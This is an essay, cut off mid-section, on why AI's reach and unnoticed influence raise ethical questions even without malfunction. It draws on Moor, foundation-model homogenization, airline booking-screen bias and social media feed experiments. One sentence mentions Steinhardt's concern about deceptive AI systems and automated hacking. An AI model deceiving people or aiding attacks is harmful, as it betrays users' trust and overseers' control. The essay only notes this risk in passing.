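# Why the scale and near-invisibility of AI matter ethically even when no system does wrong

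## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) now plays a part in much of what people read, write, decide and learn. It ranks the news, suggests phrases for emails, sorts job applications and answers questions about health or homework. Most writing on the ethics of AI deals with what goes wrong, for instance when a system discriminates against a group of applicants or a fraudster uses one to clone a voice. According to a less familiar argument, AI matters ethically even when it works as designed and no one misuses it or does anything plainly wrong. The reasons are its scale and near-invisibility. A few systems reach a very large number of people, who notice little of what the systems do to their thinking and choices. On this view, the overall pattern can matter even if no single output is right or wrong.

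The argument has two main sources. In 1985 the American philosopher James Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, described most of what a computer does as invisible to the people who use it. In 2021 Rishi Bommasani and a large group of colleagues published a report on foundation models, which developers train on broad data at large scale and then adapt to many tasks. Today's chatbots are built on such models. Section 5.6 of the report is titled "Ethics of scale". Neither text contains the whole argument, and both contain points that fit poorly with it.

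### Moor on permeation and invisibility

Moor's paper appeared in the journal *Metaphilosophy* and became a classic of computer ethics, according to Dartmouth's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing* (2024). It begins by asking what is special about computers. Moor's answer is logical malleability: people can shape a computer to carry out any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical operations connecting them. Computers were also plentiful and cheap in 1985, but Moor did not think this made them special, since pencils are plentiful and cheap too. Because a computer's states can stand for anything, arithmetic is only one of its uses, and the possible applications seemed to him limitless.

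From this Moor predicted that computing would develop in two stages, as the Industrial Revolution in England had. In the introduction stage, which he thought had lasted the previous forty years, people treat computers as tools for standard jobs and ask how well they do them. In the permeation stage, computers become an integral part of the activity, and people begin to ask what the activity is and what it is worth. One of his examples was the American presidential election of 1984. Computers had counted votes for years, but by 1984 the television networks also used them to project results, and they announced the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Such projections can affect how many people go on to vote, and for whom. The question therefore changed from how efficiently computers count votes in a fair election to what a fair election is.

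Changes of this sort create what Moor called policy vacuums. New capabilities give people new choices, and either no rules exist for those choices or the existing rules fit badly. Often the concepts needed to write good rules are also unclear. For example, before deciding how the law should protect a computer program, people have to decide whether a program is the expression of an idea, a process, or an idea that nobody can own. Moor's main argument for the importance of computer ethics is that computers are malleable and so come to be widely applied, which transforms activities and institutions and leaves policy vacuums that need filling.

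Moor then offered another argument, based on invisibility alone, for readers who did not share this vision of the future. A computer's workings are invisible in the sense that a person may know its inputs and outputs very well but have only a dim idea of the processing in between. Moor distinguished three kinds of this invisibility that have ethical significance.

Invisible abuse is the deliberate use of hidden operations to do wrong. The classic case is a bank programmer who noticed that interest calculations leave fractions of a cent after rounding and had the computer deposit them in his own account.

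Invisible programming values are judgments about what is important that get built into a program. Moor compared the programmer to a builder, who has to make some choices of their own because no specification settles every detail of a house. His best-known example is the airline reservation system SABRE, but he also described a case in which even the programmers seem to have been unaware of the choice. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had trained on a simulator that could generate malfunctions that depended on other malfunctions, but not simultaneous independent ones. In the real accident, the operators faced independent malfunctions at the same time.

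Invisible complex calculation occurs when people understand a program but still cannot follow what it computes. In 1976 mathematicians at the University of Illinois used computers to prove the four colour conjecture, that four colours are enough for any map. They split the problem into thousands of cases, and the computers ran for more than a thousand hours. A reader can examine any part of that work but, in practice, not all of it.

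Moor called the invisibility of computers' workings a blessing in terms of efficiency, because nobody wants to inspect every transaction or follow every calculation. But it also makes people vulnerable, so they need policies on when to trust computers and when not to.

Only part of this applies to ordinary operation. Invisible abuse is excluded because it is wrongdoing, and the worry about complex calculation was mainly about mistakes, which makes it a worry about malfunction. The account of values inside a program does apply, because those values are present when the program does exactly what its makers intended. The 1984 election also applies, since nobody cheated and the computers did their job. But it belongs to the argument about permeation, not invisibility, because the projections were shown on television.

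Two decades later Moor added a category that the argument about ordinary operation can use, the ethical-impact agent. In a 2006 article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, he sorted machines into ethical-impact agents, implicit ethical agents, explicit ethical agents and full ethical agents, and he returned to these classes in 2009 in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Full ethical agents have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Explicit ethical agents could identify ethical information and work out what to do about it. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security designed into them, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. Ethical-impact agents need none of these features, only actions that have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples are a digital watch that helps its owner arrive on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar,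 which reduce the exploitation of children as riders.

A machine can therefore matter ethically without making any moral decisions. But the class of such machines is so large that it includes wristwatches, so belonging to it doesn't show how much attention a machine deserves. Moor himself thought explicit ethical agents were the more rewarding subject. Some further feature has to distinguish a system that ranks the news for a whole country from a watch. Scale is the natural candidate, but the remark about pencils is a reason for caution. In 1985 Moor treated abundance only as a condition that helped computers spread, and he looked elsewhere for what made them important.

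### One model under many applications

Bommasani and colleagues make the argument about scale in their section on ethics, which starts from a comparison with manufacturing. If a defective part goes into many makes of car or aircraft, it causes trouble across whole industries. Similarly, when developers build many products on the same foundation model and adapt it only slightly, each product inherits the model's strengths, weaknesses, biases and quirks. A model's defects are also harder to foresee than a manufactured part's, because engineers understand the inner workings of such models poorly and train them with no particular task in view.

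The report's main concern is the people whom automated systems judge. Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm or underlying model. Researchers have also studied it with mathematical models. It can lead to homogenization, in which outcomes become more alike because they come from a shared system. When institutions decide in different ways, someone whom one institution misjudges may do better at the next. If both use adaptations of one model, both may reject the same person for the same arbitrary reason, and a bias that used to vary from place to place becomes standard.

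Bommasani and colleagues gave examples of AI systems sharing the same flaws. Many research groups trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and those classifiers often picked up the same shortcut, such as using green grass in the background to predict a cow. Critics of BERT, an early and widely used language model, argued that its measure of similarity was Anglocentric by default. Bommasani and colleagues drew a larger worry from such cases, that foundation models could homogenize knowledge and culture by carrying one implicit outlook, often that of a socially dominant group, into many areas of life. The evidence for shared errors is much stronger than the evidence for this cultural effect. Shared classifier errors do not show that anyone's culture has changed, and Bommasani and colleagues describe homogenization only as a potential effect and call for research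 on how far similar training data make models alike.

Bommasani and colleagues also held that developers of widely used foundation models would bear greater responsibilities of care than developers of ordinary models, because their decisions about design and deployment reach further. The duty grows with the number of people a decision affects, even if the decision is perfectly reasonable. They did not consider homogenization inevitable. Developers can widen the range of perspectives in their data, and a model can write in the voices of many different personas, although how to balance diversity against usefulness to the person asking was an open question. Their section ends by insisting that technology does not act on people as gravity does, because people choose what to build.

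In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a reply from the same year, Steinhardt complained that the report had not taken its own themes far enough. He argued that homogenization also produces inertia, because the huge body of data behind a model is hard to replace. Harmful stereotypes remained unfixed even though everyone knew about them. New capabilities seemed to take between six months and five years to go from first signs to general use, while institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. By the time a problem is apparent, machine learning may be so embedded in society that starting over is not feasible. Steinhardt had dramatic risks in mind, such as automated hacking and deceptive systems, but his point about timing applies at least as well to slow, unremarkable effects, which take longer to become apparent.

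### What people fail to see

The word "invisible" covers several conditions that are easy to confuse. Moor writes about hidden workings, where people see what goes into a computer and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Use is unnoticed when people do not know, or have stopped noticing, that a system is involved in what they are doing. Influence is unnoticed when people know they are using a system but do not notice how it changes what they think, choose or do.

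Susser's *Invisible Influence* (2019) supplied much of the material for the distinction. Susser examined systems that influence the decisions people make for themselves, whereas scholars had concentrated on systems that make decisions about people, for example in lending or policing. He took the term "choice architecture" from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for the setting in which someone chooses. Their stock example is a cafeteria, where customers tend to take the food at eye level. Online services can rearrange the options for each user, based on what they have recorded about that user's habits and weaknesses.

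Susser explains why people pay so little attention to this with an example from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Someone hammering attends to the nail and looks at the hammer only when it fails. Skilled users of any tool stop noticing it in this way, and many designers want that. Susser quotes one of them, Don Norman: "Tools should be noticed only when they break."

He therefore asked firms to help people learn what a system is for and how it works, and asked that interfaces occasionally be made less smooth so that people notice the tool. Neither remedy can replace the other, because publishing the code doesn't help a user who has forgotten that the code exists, and a label reading "sorted by AI" doesn't explain how the sorting works.

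Susser, though, passes rather quickly over the difference between failing to notice a tool and failing to notice its influence. A driver may have stopped paying attention to the navigation system and still know from experience that it tends to choose motorways. Someone who types a question to a chatbot does notice the tool, because the exchange with it is the activity, but can easily miss the slant of an answer.

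The distinction matters because AI is now constantly in the news. Publicity has most weakened the claim that AI is used unnoticed, since people who open a chatbot know what it is. Unnoticed use continues mainly where AI is a component of something else, such as a filter or a ranking, much as Moor observed that watches and cars contained computers without looking like them. AI's workings are still hidden, because no amount of coverage lets a user follow the calculations. But this bears on the argument only indirectly, since a person could know nothing about the inside of a model and still judge its effects correctly by watching the results.

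AI's influence can also still go unnoticed, and the argument depends on this sense of invisibility. Knowing in general that AI can be biased does not tell people which of their opinions this morning it influenced. The hammer example suggests another reason they may miss the influence, which is that breakdowns draw attention to a tool. Much of the news about AI concerns breakdowns, and there are none to report when it works normally. Whether people do miss the influence is an empirical question that neither Moor nor Susser tested. Answering it requires experiments in which researchers compare people who have a tool with people who do not, then ask the users what they noticed.

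Naturalisation is the slow process by which a technology comes to seem a normal part of an activity and people stop questioning it. One technology can make people readier to accept the next. Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025), in *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, remark that search engines, voice assistants and humanlike robots had "softened up" the public before ChatGPT arrived in 2022, though they think people were completely unprepared in other respects. This is a passing observation, not a finding, but it describes the process well enough.

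### The combined argument

Put together, these materials give an argument in three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI is pervasive. It mediates a large part of what people read, write, decide and learn.
2. Most of its influence goes unnoticed, and with time people come to regard the systems as a normal part of the activity and stop questioning them.
3. This influence shapes what people value and what they can achieve.
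4. Therefore the ordinary operation of AI is an ethical matter, even when no system malfunctions and nobody does wrong.

To mediate here means to stand between people and the world in a way that shapes what they perceive, choose and can do. Few people would now dispute that AI does this widely, though the literature tends to say so without giving figures. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) treats the spread of these systems into practices of reasoning, judgment and mutual understanding as an ethical question in its own right. *The Ethics Engine* (2025), on measuring the values that language models express, lists tutoring children and shaping political discourse among the things AI already does. Susser does give figures, but they cover much more than AI. For instance, a 2016 estimate that the average American spends nearly eleven hours a day in front of screens includes television.

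The conclusion follows from the premises only with a further assumption, roughly that anything with a large influence on people's values and abilities calls for ethical assessment. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) comes close to supplying this assumption when it denies that any technology of scale is value neutral. It thereby rejects the neutrality thesis, which holds that technologies carry no values and only their uses can be good or bad. The phrase "an ethical matter" also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the conclusion is only that a system has consequences for good or ill, which is true but hardly worth arguing for, because the same is true of a wristwatch. On the strong reading, which is more interesting, somebody has a duty to examine the system's effects and answer for them. The premise about unnoticed influence matters most for the strong reading, because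 people can discount an influence, complain about it or go elsewhere only if they are aware of it. When they are unaware, the case for giving the duty to someone else becomes stronger.

The argument goes further than its sources on several points. Moor kept permeation and invisibility apart, and designed the argument from invisibility to stand even for a reader who rejected the forecast about permeation. Joining the two loses that advantage, because the combined argument fails if either half fails. However, both of Moor's arguments end in policy vacuums, and unnoticed influence would explain why such a vacuum can last, because people do not make rules for a change they have not seen.

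Bommasani and colleagues wrote mostly about people on the receiving end of a decision. An applicant rejected by a model at least knows about the rejection. Their section covers the values of the person using a model only briefly, in discussing the worry about culture. Susser did write about users, but his cases involve someone who set out to steer them. In one, a fitness app responded to a day of little walking with a list of healthy work habits, one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. This probably doesn't count as ordinary operation, since the deception looks like a wrong in itself.

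Susser bases his proposed duty of care on the political philosopher Robert Goodin's principle that if one party's interests are vulnerable to another's actions and choices, the second party has a special responsibility to protect them. This principle extends beyond Susser's cases because it doesn't require an intention to manipulate, so it is compatible with the claim by Bommasani and colleagues that wider reach brings greater duties.

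The premise about values departs furthest from Moor. In an earlier paper, from 1979, Moor asked which decisions computers should never make, and he ruled out only decisions about what our basic goals and values should be. For any other decision, he thought the choice to hand it over depends on how competent the computer has proved to be and whether its use serves human goals. Those goals were his standard for judging everything else, and he took them to be fairly constant. If the use of AI gradually alters what people value, that standard changes without any computer breaking his prohibition by deciding what the values are. A system could then score well by the standards of people whose preferences it had helped to form. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, goes further and suggests that the prohibition is impossible to keep because values are so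 closely intertwined with computer decision making.

### What scale adds

An invented example helps show why it matters that many people share one system. Suppose 100 million people each have to choose between two options, and without advice they would split evenly. They consult 10,000 human advisers, each with 10,000 clients. Every adviser has a slight bias towards one option or the other, typically about one percentage point, and the biases are random and independent. An adviser with a bias of exactly one point changes the choices of about 100 clients.

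Across the 10,000 advisers, the biases largely cancel. The average of independent random biases is typically the size of a single bias divided by the square root of their number. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the average bias is about 0.01 percentage points, a net shift of about 10,000 of the 100 million choices. If everyone instead consults a single adviser who also has a bias of one point, nothing cancels it, and a million choices move in the same direction. That is a hundred times as many, although the typical client gets advice no worse than before.

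The figure of 10,000 is a net figure, which limits what the example proves. If the independent biases follow a bell curve, roughly 800,000 people still choose differently because of their adviser, about half of them in each direction. So the shared adviser does not sway many more people than the independent ones did, but it sways them all in the same direction. If the harm lies in what happens to each person, it makes little difference whether the adviser is shared. But the common direction matters for an election or for the range of opinions in a country.

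Real advisers were never fully independent either. Teachers use the same textbooks and journalists read each other's work. Even a very small correlation stops biases from cancelling out as fully. If the biases of any two advisers have a correlation of just 0.01, the typical average bias rises from 0.01 to about 0.1 points, and the net shift rises from 10,000 choices to about 100,000. We should therefore compare a society that already had some shared biases with one that has more of them. Competing models and different adaptations of the same model reduce how much bias is shared. Personalisation of the kind Susser described may do so too, unless it steers different people to the same end by different routes.

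A shared adviser has a clear advantage in that a correction reaches everybody at once, but somebody has to find the bias first. No client can detect a shift of one percentage point from a single piece of advice. A pollster needs nearly 10,000 answers to reduce the usual margin of error on an even split to one point. The company that runs the adviser has that many records, but its clients usually don't.

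## An airline booking screen: values hidden in a ranking

American travel agents in the early 1980s relied on shared systems of this kind to look up flights on their computer terminals. An airline usually owned the system. The largest, SABRE, belonged to American Airlines. Moor used it as his example of values that programmers build into a program without users necessarily seeing them.

The airlines first tried to build a joint booking system, but the project collapsed in 1976 for lack of money, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit recounted in *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. United Airlines, Inc.* (1991). Three weeks later United announced its own system, Apollo, and American soon responded with SABRE. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and travel agents came to depend on computers to keep track of fares and flights.

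By 1985, 43 percent of US travel agencies, measured by revenue, used SABRE and 27 percent used Apollo, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985). Few agencies had more than one system. In many cities a single system handled over 70 percent of the revenue that agents booked, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

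### How the order favoured the owner

An agent typed in the route and the time the customer wanted, and the system returned a list of flights, supposedly with the most suitable first. The screen had room for eight. An airline that owned a system could move its own flights up the list by adding a "penalty" to other airlines' flights. The Seventh Circuit gave the hypothetical example of a customer who wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at noon, and United has an identical one at 12:25. If United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flights, it ranks the noon flight as if it left at 12:30 and lists United's flight first.

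The screen showed the true departure times, so a reasonably alert agent would not have thought United's flight was more convenient. But many customers didn't much mind when they left, which gave the agent little reason to look further. Owners could also push a rival's flight onto the next screen, which agents saw only if they pressed a button.

Owners also sold the advantage to other airlines, which from the late 1970s could become "cohosts" of SABRE or Apollo, paying a fee on each booking in return for better treatment on the screen. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California gave this account in *In Re Air Passenger Comp. Res. Sys. Antitrust Lit* (1988) and described every system as biased to some degree.

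It is uncertain how much business the bias moved. A 1983 analysis for United estimated that the airline's revenue rose by 13 percent when an agency used Apollo instead of a competing airline's system. United later cut the estimate to about half, objecting that it included tickets the airline had merely avoided losing to a competitor's system. Consultants for 11 rival airlines kept the full figure. The GAO reviewed both sides' calculations and found the evidence too weak to support any estimate. Even the 13 percent figure would not measure the effect of screen order alone, since the consultants assumed that airlines that owned booking systems would keep half of the extra revenue after a ban on biased screens.

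Braniff, an airline that went bankrupt for a time, sued American, claiming that the bias had contributed to its financial difficulties. Other airlines and travel agents complained to Congress. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that the preferential display of American's flights, and the market share this brought, was the competitive reason for building the system. The industry therefore knew about the bias, but passengers were much less likely to know, because they typically spoke to an agent and never saw the screen.

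### The rules of 1984

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, and the Justice Department began investigating in 1982. The Board concluded that agents and their customers could neither stop the owners from biasing the displays nor offset the effect, according to a later summary in the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997). Rival airlines could not stop them either. Leaving a system in protest made no sense because, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit pointed out, an airline would save a $1.75 booking fee but could lose a fare of $300 or $400.

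The Board issued its rules in July 1984, and they took effect that November. Owners could no longer use an airline's identity to select or rank flights in a system's main display. They also had to charge all airlines the same fee for the same service and offer the marketing data from their systems for sale. United challenged the rules in court and lost. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that the agency didn't need proof that anyone had been deceived to ban practices that tended to deceive consumers. That lower standard matters when an influence goes unnoticed, because the people affected can't testify to it.

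Private antitrust suits had less success. In 1988 the district judge thought the rival airlines had exaggerated the obstacles to competition, reasoning that a biased system gives agents a reason to look for a better one. The judge rejected two of the airlines' main claims, and the appeals court agreed in 1991. Those claims were mostly about access and fees, so the rulings did not establish that biased screens were lawful.

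The airline case is good evidence that a ranking can serve its owner's interests without most of the people affected noticing. But because American and United set out to favour themselves, it is poor evidence that a system matters ethically when nobody does wrong. The Board relied partly on a law against unfair and deceptive practices when it stopped them. Moor allowed that the programmer of a biased service might be innocent, since others may use a program in ways its author did not intend, but in that case whoever chose to use it that way is at fault.

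### Three flights and three orders

Moor also argued that even someone trying to write a completely unbiased booking service has to make choices that each build certain values into the program. They have to decide whether to list airlines alphabetically, how many to show at once, whether to include flights just before the requested time, and how long a period after it to cover.

In this invented example, three airlines fly between the same two cities at the same price, and all times are in the same time zone.

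| Airline | Departs | Arrives | Journey time | Comes first when the program ranks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldine | 9:15 | 14:15 | 5 h | Name of airline |
| Borough | 8:00 | 12:30 | 4 h 30 min | Departure time |
| Crest | 10:15 | 13:15 | 3 h | Journey time |

Each of the three orders puts a different airline on top, though none involves a penalty or a payment. Ranking by departure time suits a traveller who wants to arrive early, and ranking by journey time suits one who dislikes sitting in planes and airports. Alphabetical order puts Aldine first even though its flight takes longest and arrives last. It ignores the quality of the service, which is also why it looks the most impartial.

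The time window also matters. If the customer asks for a flight at 8:30, a program that lists only departures in the following hour shows Aldine alone. It omits Borough, which leaves half an hour too early, and Crest, which leaves 45 minutes too late.

Shuffling the flights at random for each search would still favour one value over another, because it would put fairness between airlines ahead of travellers' convenience. Over many searches every airline would get an equal share of first places, but travellers would have to hunt for the flight they want. Letting users choose the order is better, though somebody still has to choose the default. By 1997 US rules let travel agencies adapt their displays with other companies' software, but the Department of Transportation found that relatively few seemed to do so.

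With only three flights, as in the example, the order hardly matters because anyone can read the whole list. It starts to matter when there are dozens of flights and the screen has only eight lines. Moor's claim that every design involves some such choice is convincing, but it doesn't imply that every choice has consequences worth worrying about.

### Neutral criteria that suited the owners

After 1984 some owners looked for other ways to favour themselves. The ban covered only the main display, so several added biased secondary displays. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, eventually prohibited these. Criteria that mentioned no airline were harder to deal with. The rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) still printed years after it had lapsed, barred systems from ranking flights by factors "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity".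 They could use any other feature of the service, provided they did so consistently for all airlines and markets. This wording appears to forbid ranking flights alphabetically by airline, but it allows ranking them by journey time, whichever airline that helps.

An airline that owned a booking system could choose ranking criteria that suited the way it ran its flights. American Airlines once asked regulators to reduce the weight other systems gave to journey time. Its internal documents showed that sorting by journey time tended to rank its flights lower.

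The clearest dispute concerned Apollo in the 1990s. Its main American owners, United and US Airways, sent many passengers through large hub airports, where they changed planes. Apollo ranked flights largely by how close they left to the time the customer had requested. This often placed slow connections above flights that stopped without a change of plane, even though the rule sounds like a sensible service to the customer. Alaska Airlines, which did not run a hub network, estimated that the displays could cost it $15 million a year. The travel agents' association complained that its members should not have to search through five screens to find a faster flight.

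Galileo, the company that operated Apollo, replied that if all the single-plane flights came first, agents would have to scroll past many that left at the wrong time. The Department of Transportation rejected this argument because Galileo had no evidence that agents had ever complained about the scrolling. In 1997 it required every display either to give journey time significant weight in selecting flights or to rank single-plane flights above connections. It also required each system to offer one display that did not automatically favour connections on a single airline. Travellers usually prefer such connections, but always favouring them could hide a better connection that used two airlines.

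This dispute is closer to ordinary operation than the original SABRE bias, because the ranking worked as designed, applied one rule to everybody and had a respectable rationale. But it isn't a clear example, because the displays benefited Galileo's owners and Galileo kept them for three years after the department first questioned them. The department's own position in the early 1990s is a better example. It recognised that owners might be choosing neutral-looking criteria to help themselves, but it saw no significant harm to competition and left the criteria alone. It also doubted that there was a single best way to display flights. If that is right, even a regulator with no commercial interest cannot specify a ranking free of values, though it can still rule out bad ones.

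Most of the rules expired on 31 January 2004, and the ban on biased displays expired on 31 July. By then the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling more and more tickets on their own websites, according to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004). The department kept the ban longer because it thought the systems might well bias their displays if it ended at once, and could possibly sell the better positions. No one had found a neutral way to order flights, but the department decided to rely on the market and on its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices.

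### Bias without a culprit, and how to look for it

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced terms for such problems in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups, and classified bias by its origin.

Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices or attitudes that are older than the system, including the wishes of the people who commission it. American's preference for its own flights is an example. Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from the way designers solve a technical problem. Friedman and Nissenbaum gave the example of airline screens, which hold only a few flights, so any ranking that regularly sends some airlines to later screens puts them at a disadvantage. Much more is at stake when a database for matching organ donors with patients favours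 whoever appears on the first screen. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, as knowledge, values or the users change. For example, a preference for connections on a single airline could become unfair after large airlines began selling their partners' flights as their own.

Technical and emergent bias can occur without anyone intending it, so these categories are more useful than the SABRE scandal for thinking about ordinary operation. But the word "unfairly" makes the definition narrower than Moor's idea of values in a program. All three rankings of the invented flights contain values, but a ranking counts as biased in this sense only if someone can show that it treats an airline or a group of travellers unfairly.

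In *Method in Computer Ethics* (2000), the philosopher Philip Brey criticised Moor for treating the field as largely a matter of solving moral problems that people had already recognised. Brey argued that much of the work is revealing the moral importance of practices that appear neutral, and he wanted researchers to look for hidden values in them before anyone complained. He called this disclosive computer ethics. The criticism is a little unfair to Moor, whose questions about the booking service do this kind of work, but Brey turned the idea into a method.

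Researchers first examine a system using a loose, common-sense notion of a widely shared value, such as justice, autonomy, democracy or privacy. They then use moral theory to reach a more exact judgment. Brey preferred this order because people who reject a particular theory of fairness may still accept that a system treats someone unfairly in the everyday sense. For the booking screen, researchers would first check whether some airlines' flights regularly appear lower than their times and connections would suggest, then consider whether that is an injustice and what the rules should be. The first stage ideally needs computer scientists and social scientists as well as philosophers, since the effect depends on both the program and how travel agents use it.

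In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, Brey (2009) also separated bias against a system's users from bias against the people or organisations it represents. The rival airlines belong to the second group, since the screen listed their flights. Passengers took the flights but fit neither group easily, because the agent operated the terminal and the list described airlines. The airlines could measure their losses and hire consultants and lawyers, but a passenger who left 25 minutes later than necessary had little reason to suspect anything.

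## Social media feeds: influence that users do not notice

A social media feed, like an airline booking screen, is a ranked list that hardly anyone reads to the end. Travel agents who typed the same request into SABRE generally saw the same flights in the same order, so rival airlines could check where their own flights ranked. Feeds offer no such common list. Meta, which owns Facebook, ranks a separate feed for each of more than 2 billion people, who rarely see anyone else's.

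### How a program puts posts in order

Ranking starts with a pool of candidate posts. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, these are posts from the user's friends, the pages they follow and the groups they have joined, minus any that the company has flagged for breaking its rules. X, formerly Twitter, also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in different ways, such as by liking, sharing or replying to it. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

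X released the code for its main feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the accompanying notes, X said it had removed every feature that engineers had designed by hand. A model based on Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now predicts users' reactions to posts.

An earlier release, from 2023, included a file of weights. If the file was accurate, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The table below applies those three weights to invented probabilities for one user.

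| Post | Chance of a like (weight 0.5) | Chance of a retweet (weight 1) | Chance of a reply (weight 27) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult aimed at the other party | 5% | 2% | 4% | 1.13 |
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.38 |
| A report on the city budget | 6% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.20 |

This user is four times as likely to like the photo as the insult, but the insult comes first because the user is more likely to reply to it. If a reply counted no more than a like, the photo would come first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* reports that the real formula had more terms, including a heavily weighted one for the chance that the user would mark a tweet as uninteresting. It adds that platforms change their weights often.

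The model predicts what one person will do, and the rest is arithmetic, so none of these steps involves a moral judgment about the post. People make their judgments beforehand, when they write the rules on banned posts and decide how much weight to give a reply. An engineer may set that weight only to keep users active.

What people react to can differ from what they would choose if asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet. The ranked tweets expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Overall, users wanted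 to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets by what users had said they wanted. Users would see less anger in the new order but also fewer tweets from the other political side, so this way of ranking involves a trade-off too.

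### Whether users know about the ranking

In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published a study of 40 Facebook users, more than half of whom did not know that the site filtered their feed. Some had assumed that posts were missing because friends had chosen to leave them out. The researchers then showed participants an unfiltered version of their feed. Many of those who hadn't known about the filtering were surprised and angry at first, but by the end most participants were satisfied with what Facebook showed them. Forty people are too few to estimate how common such ignorance was, even in 2015. The participants' later satisfaction also suggests that people who learn about a ranking do not necessarily object to it.

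Larger surveys have covered AI in general. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center gave about 11,000 American adults six multiple-choice questions about which features of familiar products used AI. Thirty percent answered all six correctly, and only about half knew that email services use AI to pick out spam. This was within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so more people might answer correctly today. A quiz can't show whether people think about the ranking while they scroll, or whether they know how it affects their opinions, which would take experiments to find out.

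### The 2020 election experiments

In a field experiment, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and leave other users' feeds as they are. Meta and a group of outside academics ran several of these experiments around the 2020 American election, and the first results came out in 2023.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a newest-first one. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw quite different content. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources became more common on both platforms, while uncivil posts became less common on Facebook. Date order also affects what users see, so it is not a neutral baseline either.

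Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on how far apart people were on the issues, how much they knew about politics, or affective polarisation (dislike of people in the opposing party). Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that the feed did not affect whether people voted either. In a companion experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds and again found no significant difference in polarisation.

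In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) left the ranking on but, for three months, moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of about half of their 23,377 participants. Such posts fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what these users saw. Posts from the other political side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, because much of the space went to sources with no clear leaning. These users also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

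The researchers had chosen eight measures of political attitudes in advance, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. None changed measurably. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population past about 5 percent of other people. Most estimates were much closer to zero.

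Nyhan and colleagues gave several possible reasons. Politics made up only about 7 percent of what the typical user saw on Facebook, and people also hear about it from friends and television. Persuasion is difficult, perhaps especially in the last weeks of a presidential campaign. They also noted that showing people more like-minded posts might increase polarisation more than showing them fewer reduces it. For ethical reasons, they hadn't tested showing people more.

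Iyer reports that the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. His criticism is a reason to want experiments on other questions, done without Meta, but it gives little reason to doubt these results, since the academics published their analysis plans in advance and Meta could not block publication.

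### Two experiments on X

The Facebook experiments changed the sources or order of posts but did not single out hostile ones. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did, run on X during the 2024 presidential campaign without the company's help. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

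The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that sent their feed to the researchers' server before they saw it. A language model then checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of them. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of an ordinary feed. After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some users' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that fellow participants had seen to other users' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds the extension did not alter.

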